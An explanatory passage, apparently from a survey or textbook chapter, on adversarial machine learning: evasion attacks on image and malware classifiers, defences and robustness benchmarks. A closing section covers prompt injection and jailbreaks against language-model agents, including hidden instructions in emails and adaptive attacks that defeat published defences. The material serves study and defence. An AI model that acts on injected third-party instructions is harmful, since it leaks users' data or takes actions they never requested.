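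More efficient methods estimate the gradient from fewer queries or search without it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At a hundred tests a day, the fraudster could send 1,000 in ten days.

Some models return only a label. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that deployed malware detectors often work this way, applying a threshold to a score that the user never sees. Hiding the score slows evasion but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still use the Boundary Attack. She starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like x, and moves it towards x in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong.

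An attacker may not need to query the target while searching for adversarial examples, because they often transfer from one model to another. She can build them on a surrogate model, whose gradients she can calculate, and then send them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between six MNIST classifiers. Examples made for one classifier caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others. In the 87.1% case, random noise of the same average size caused only 5% errors.

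Even a crude surrogate can work. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 files labelled by the target, a small-scale form of model extraction, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Perturbations can also carry over between images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes barely visible changes that each make a network misclassify most natural images and also work well on other networks.

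How well an attack transfers depends on both the surrogate and the target. Mądry and colleagues reduced their robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% by attacking it directly. With the same number of steps, examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. Examples from a copy with ordinary training left it at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered photographs. An attacker who doesn't know how a company trained its model may therefore pick a surrogate that is of little use.

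### Where a small norm is the wrong limit

An attacker altering a malicious program only needs it to run and do its damage. It doesn't have to look like the original, because nobody compares the two. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) cites an attack that added 2 to 10 kilobytes to the end of Windows program files. This is a large change by any norm, but it doesn't affect how the programs run because of where the bytes were added. Changing even one byte in the wrong place can stop a program from working.

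A more general definition replaces the budget with a set of allowed inputs, A(x). The attacker succeeds if they can find a misclassified input in this set. For photographs, A(x) might contain every image within ε of the original. For the PDF files, it contained files with up to a maximum number of added keywords. For the fraudster's invoice, it contains every wording that keeps the bank details and might still persuade an accountant to pay. However, A(x) is harder to write down than a norm. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic.

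Stickers on road signs are another poor fit for a small ℓ∞ bound. A sticker covers only part of the sign but may change those pixels from black to white, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is close to the maximum. Drivers can see the sticker and still recognise the sign. The attack must also work as distance, angle and light change. To achieve this, the attacker can simulate many views of the sign and choose the pattern that works best on average, a technique called expectation over transformation.

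Some attacks don't attach anything to the sign, so a norm measured on the sign itself would not measure their effect. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes one in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier read as 80 km/h. Another used flickering LEDs to put stripes into the camera's image that people at the roadside could not see.

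### A test on four production cars

Most sticker experiments have used academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to hide a sign from the car. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and designed the stickers on two publicly available surrogate models.

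They drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, each tested three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop sign recognition of the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring these attacks between academic models.

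Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works independently at each with a probability of 0.9, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With a probability of only 0.1 at each of the 20 moments, the attack succeeds about 88% of the time.

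Memory doesn't explain which cars resisted, though, because the only car without it withstood every attack and the car that failed had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate models may have mattered more. The other three cars may still be vulnerable, since an attacker could design stickers for a particular car, and the tests covered only one speed and one kind of weather. The study does show that a success rate measured on an academic model is a poor estimate of the risk to cars sold to the public.

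### Evasion outside the laboratory

Criminals try to evade deployed models, usually with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several American states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes and pictures of others. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. In 2022, federal prosecutors alleged that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

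Researchers have also evaded commercial products, including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

The best evidence on attackers' methods comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients or any other optimisation. But pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the sample can't show how common such pages were or how attackers made them.

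## Whether evasion can be removed

Researchers disagree about why small changes to an input fool accurate models. If the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, no classifier can avoid the problem, but if it is the training data or the size of the model, developers may be able to reduce it.

### High-dimensional geometry

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) start from the fact that, in high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and everything within 0.1 of it cover about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,001 dimensions, the equivalent region covers at least 99.6%. If a classifier labels at most half of that sphere "cat", nearly every point on it is within 0.1 of a point not labelled "cat".

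Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem. It has three premises:

1. The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube.
2. It gives the label in question to at most half of the cube.
3. The images that truly belong to the class are spread out, with a probability density of at most U. (An even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1.)

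Take a random image from the class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or would do so after some change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, is then at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The original paper has 2π in the exponent, but its lemma gives π, as does the version in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, a budget of ε = 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of its images. An attacker could use up that budget by changing every value by less than 5 brightness levels out of 255.

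The third premise is the weak point, because photographs of cats look nothing like random pixels. If all the images of a class fitted into a box half as wide as the cube in every dimension, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give no guarantee for ε below about 26, or 0.47 per value, which is almost enough to turn any image grey. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that, although most points in a region may be near its boundary, this doesn't explain adversarial examples if the real images are all in the middle.

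Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters in itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness if the budget grows in proportion. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about as many values, and found the photographs far easier to attack. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions, and called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget. Their guarantee is weak for the ℓ∞ norm, which most tests use.

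### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any number that a model can calculate from an image x, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. A feature with an average of 0.3 is useful, but if the attacker can lower that average by 0.5, it drops to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

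"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that ordinary training rewards any feature that helps a model predict the label, robust or not. Image collections contain many useful features that small changes to an image can reverse. Models learn to rely on these features, and attackers can exploit this. The argument also explains transfer, where an attack built for one model works on another, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar features.

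They tested it with a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They took each training image, for example a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

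Nearly all the training labels would look wrong to a person. Yet when the target classes were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The network must have learned something about real cats from the small alterations.

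One objection is that the alterations may have added faint traces of features that people do use. Gabriel Goh, a critic of the paper, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely meets this objection. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target by a fixed rule, so the target for every dog, for example, was "cat". Training on visibly dog-like features then pushed the network towards answering "cat", which should have made it worse on real photographs, but it still scored 43.7%.

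Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. Networks trained on these examples cannot learn to classify real images, and the examples do not transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that evasion may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that one cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

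This explanation doesn't make evasion inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training fails to find it. They also built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

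Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that models may be too small. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 0.5, an input change of size 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.05. For a model with p parameters and n training examples of d dimensions each, they prove that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

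√(nd/p)

if the model fits its training data closely enough to reproduce some of the noise in the labels. With 1,000 examples of 100 dimensions, a model with 1,000 parameters has a constant of about 10 or more. It takes about 100,000 parameters to get down to 1.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the parameter values are not enormous, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of the data rarely strays far from its average. The proof relies mainly on the last assumption. Because a smooth function hardly varies on such data, the chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond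 Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) cover other assumptions about the data.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in robustly trained networks at the time. They call their reasoning highly speculative, and the result depends on the effective dimension of the images. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so this dimension is much lower than the number of values in a photograph, but nobody knows by how much. Bubeck and Sellke assume it is about a hundred times lower. They also cite an estimate that it is only about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which some robust models already had.

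Even if the estimate is right, size is necessary for robustness but may not be sufficient. The law concerns how closely a model fits its training data, and a developer can avoid it by stopping training before the model fits the noise. Larger models are also not always more robust in practice. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), an ImageNet model with 50 million parameters kept 53.6% accuracy under attack, while one with 104 million kept 49.6%.

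### Human vision

People can usually still name the object in an adversarial image. Human judgement is itself a classifier, so if perturbations up to a given size never change it, geometry cannot rule out a classifier that is robust to them.

An attack can sometimes change an image's correct label, even within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people labelled attacked images. The participants scored about 90%, because roughly 10% of the images no longer fitted their original labels. The alterations can also mean something to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people who had to guess which label a computer had given an adversarial image did well above chance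 on most of the images tested.

Human vision is weaker evidence that evasion can be removed than it seems, because the attacks in these studies were designed for neural networks. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so participants faced only transferred attacks, which often fail against models too. The studies show that a classifier can withstand attacks designed for today's networks, but they didn't test attacks designed for human vision.

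### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to train the model on adversarial examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has altered every example:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + dᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where each maximum is over all dᵢ with ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Each update changes the parameters, so the developer has to run the attack again for the next batch. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

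The earlier linear model with 1,000 weak features shows why adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. If the features together add an average of 0.8 in favour of the correct class, an attacker who moves each by 0.01 lowers that average by 1.0, to −0.2. The same change to a single strong feature with a weight of 1 and an average of 0.5 would lower its contribution by only 0.01. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to rely on the strong feature and ignore the weak ones, even though they are good evidence when nobody is attacking.

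RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The loss in ordinary accuracy has since shrunk, and the top entry reaches 93.68%. But the listed undefended network is old, and the best undefended models now get close to 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with stronger undefended ones and finds that the robust models' ordinary accuracy is 8.5 to 20 percentage points lower.

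Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the changes over which the maximum is taken. A network trained against small changes to every pixel has not been trained against a sticker, which makes large changes to one part of the image.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many early defences made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the model's errors. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the model classifies an image. A pixel of 0.449 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.451 becomes 0.5, so a tiny change can still affect the classification. But rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails, and the developer records a high robust accuracy.

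Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers developed ways around each kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. An attacker can keep the rounding when she runs the model but calculate the gradient as if it weren't there.
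- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that randomly alters the input or the network each time. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from running a network's output back through further networks many times. An attacker can replace this long calculation with a simpler one that gives nearly the same result.

A common sign that a defence is hiding its gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the white-box attack must be faulty. Researchers have used a checklist of five such signs as evidence that their own defences don't hide gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the checklist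 and still hide them.

Sound evaluation therefore requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. RobustBench starts with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and its founding paper, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit stronger ones. Several entries' scores have fallen as a result. One defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% after testers added adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on. Another fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when testers restarted their attacks more often.

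### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one that works with any classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, the defender classifies many copies, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

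R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In the worst case for the defender, the 10% of noisy copies that get another label all lie beyond a flat boundary. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image halfway there, 74% of the noisy copies still get the top label, and that share falls to 50% only when the image reaches the boundary.

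The defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", she can be more than 99.9% confident that the true probability is above 0.9, but classifying that one image takes 1,000 runs of the model. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) points out that the method still scales to large networks.

A certified radius of 0.64 is small when the attacker can alter every pixel. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it allows each to change by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than half a level. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the images harder to classify. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same within the radius, not that it is correct.

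Other methods can certify robustness within an ℓ∞ budget, but they greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at the usual budget of 8 levels and an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. The best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven bound is nearly tight.

### How robust the best models are

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, as of April 2026, shows the progress of adversarial training. All the figures in the table are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and take into account the adaptive attacks that testers have submitted.

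| Best entry published in | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top entry with an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The ranking has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the record may still stand because researchers have stopped submitting models, not because progress has stopped.

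Results on ImageNet are lower, even though the usual budget is only half as large. At 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports 78.80% ordinary accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack for Swin-L, a large network, with MeanSparse added to filter its internal signals after training. On CIFAR-10, adaptive attacks cut the scores of two MeanSparse models by 2.2 and 3.1 points, so the ImageNet figure under attack may also be too high.

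Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate robust accuracy to model size and the amount and quality of training data. These predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about the score that people achieved in their study. If about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, a model could score much higher only by learning to give wrong answers. The best score is about 16 points below 90%. It rose by about 2 points a year from 2020 to 2024 and at that rate would reach 90% in about 2032, though progress should slow as it approaches that level.

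Closing some of the gap may take little extra computing power, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier leading methods used more than their level of robustness required. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that the Bartoldson study and one from 2023 both concluded that scale alone won't fully solve the problem for images.

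## Prompt injection and jailbreaks in language models

An attacker who targets a language model seldom has to keep within a perturbation budget, because she can write any text she likes. Her two main options are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get past the training that makes the model refuse certain requests, such as one for a phishing email. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that injections harm particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

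*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms differently. It calls the third-party attack indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the application developer's instructions, for example by getting a translation service to do something other than translate. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the model's refusal training.

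### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. The software around it builds this sequence by joining the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's request and whatever the model's tools return, such as search results or emails. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but nothing in the architecture makes the model follow the text in one part and treat the text in another only as information. The model learns any such distinction in training.

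Suppose an employee asks an email assistant that can read and send mail to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a supplier, gives a new delivery date and asks the recipient to reply with the word "received". The assistant should mention this request in its summary, whereas it should carry out the same request if the employee types it. The model has to infer the difference from context, and when it infers wrongly, it sends a reply that the employee never asked for. That reply is harmless here, but a dishonest sender could ask for private mail in the same way.

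A rule that emails never contain instructions would be too strict. If the employee had said "deal with my messages", she might have wanted a reply sent to the supplier. Wallace and colleagues say that a model could ignore every instruction from less trusted sources, but that this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's search term straight into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

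Wallace and colleagues took SQL injection as a model for solving prompt injection, since engineers had dealt with it by no longer treating user input as privileged instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). He argues that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no part of a prompt that it is bound to treat as data. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training the model to prefer some sources all add a distinction between instructions and data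 that the technology lacks. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

The best answer to this comes from system designers, whose work David C recommends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes software that stores untrusted text in a variable. The model that controls the tools can pass the variable on but never receives its contents. This is close to a parameterised query, and an assistant could use it to file the supplier's message without any risk from the wording. The method stops working when the next action depends on what the message means, because the assistant then has to read the message, whereas a database can store a visitor's name without understanding it.

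### A weakness of the model or of the system

Wallace and colleagues say that prompt injections target applications, not the models themselves. If an assistant can't send mail, nobody can make it leak a secret by mail. David C compares injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a privileged program to act for them. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model reading a stranger's email to an employee shouldn't be able to send mail from the employee's account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

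Some injections depend on faulty software. Developers train models to give more weight to text labelled as coming from a trusted source, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is therefore a security requirement. If the software labels a web page as a system message, the model follows it, as it was trained to do.

Even if an engineer rewrites the email assistant's software to label every source correctly, the model may still act on the supplier's sentence, so the weakness passes the general test for a model vulnerability. It also isn't limited to one product. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 test scenarios and against several families of models. Further training can make a model more resistant even when the system around it stays the same. The tendency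 to follow misplaced instructions is therefore a property of the model, but it takes the system's permissions to turn that tendency into a leak or a deleted file. A company that rents its model can usually change only the permissions.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over third-party content. When the input contained instructions that the model should ignore, they trained it to respond as it would have without seeing them. The training improved resistance to system message extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

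Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. They write the rule with sets. If B is the set of responses that the higher ranks allow, and C is the set that satisfies the next instruction, then the new allowed set is

B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B if they do not.

Suppose the developer requires English and the user asks for a summary, so B contains only English summaries. An email's demand for an answer entirely in French has no overlap with B, so the model should ignore it. The supplier's request is harder because the assistant can write an English summary and also send "received". Taken literally, the rule allows the request unless someone of higher rank has ruled out such replies. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

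Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote messages with conflicting instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program then checked whether each response followed the higher-ranked instruction. The average share that did rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. Ordinary quality fell a little. The trained version won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 71% before training.

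Training on more prompt injection attacks doesn't necessarily make agents harder to hijack, since a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

### Designs that limit what an injection can cause

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models. (An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools.) They propose instead that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

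| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Injected text can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful powers reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | A document can get itself wrongly classified |
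| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | The second model may extract a wrong value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Injected text can change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request can still affect earlier steps |

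With the second design, the email assistant would commit in advance to reading the messages and summarising them, and to nothing else. The supplier's sentence could then distort the summary but couldn't make the assistant send anything. The design wouldn't protect an employee who says "deal with my messages", because the assistant can't list its actions until it has read the messages.

Asking the user to approve every sensitive action keeps more of the agent's usefulness, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Some companies have begun to use stricter controls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft method that blocks indirect injection by using fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to control how information flows through an agent.

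### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences had looked nearly perfect because their developers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 of them. Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time:

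- Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors screened text for attacks. Three let through more than 90%, and the most resistant let through 71%.
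- MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious repeated actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded in every case. By contrast, simple algorithms had been far better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers.

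Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large amount of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence scores. They measured whether someone could break a defence, not what resources a criminal would need to do it. None of the 12 defences works by removing the agent's ability to act, so the results are not evidence against the designs in the table.

### Measured success rates

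Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on the Gray Swan platform, with help from several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and kept any sign of it out of the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

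Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers. On the other hand, they had only one turn to influence the agent, and the rates include beginners' failed experiments. The competition doesn't show how often injection happens in practice. OWASP, which publishes lists of the main software risks, still ranks prompt injection as the most serious threat to language model applications, though there have been few incidents, according to the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

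Attack success rates against the same model are much higher in a test with stronger attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within a hundred attempts would exceed 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that some targets are much harder than others and that repetition helps less against them.

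Anthropic has since published rates for several newer Claude models, and VentureBeat and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported some of them:

| Model | Test | Success without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
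| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 1 adaptive attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |

These figures don't form a trend. Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, but VentureBeat attributes its figure to an adaptive attack tool, so the worse result may reflect a stronger attack more than a weaker model. Only the two Gray Swan rows are directly comparable. In that comparison, Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark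 used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A real attacker could write new attacks for Opus 5.

The absence of successful attacks in the browser test depends on two further layers, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that without them Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 5, which failed 0.93% of the time. The test also can't rule out a low success rate for attacks. If its 129 scenarios were independent and the true rate were 2.3%, it would still record no successes about one time in twenty.

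OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to 99.79% of indirect injection queries, up from 96.23%. About one query in 480 still succeeded. OpenAI generated these queries with automated attackers and also trains its models against automated attackers of the same kind, so an outsider using different methods might succeed more often.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives jailbreak results for 15 models. The attacks, described in the title as prompt injection, were user messages meant to get past the models' refusals. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell for three of Amazon's models. Cisco, which sells security products, tested the models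 without the filters that developers often add. Turning on one model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate against it from 88.3% to 43.5%.

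## Poisoning: corrupting what a model learns

In a poisoning attack, the attacker uses control over part of the training data or training process to change what the model learns. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, by contrast, leave the model's parameters unchanged.

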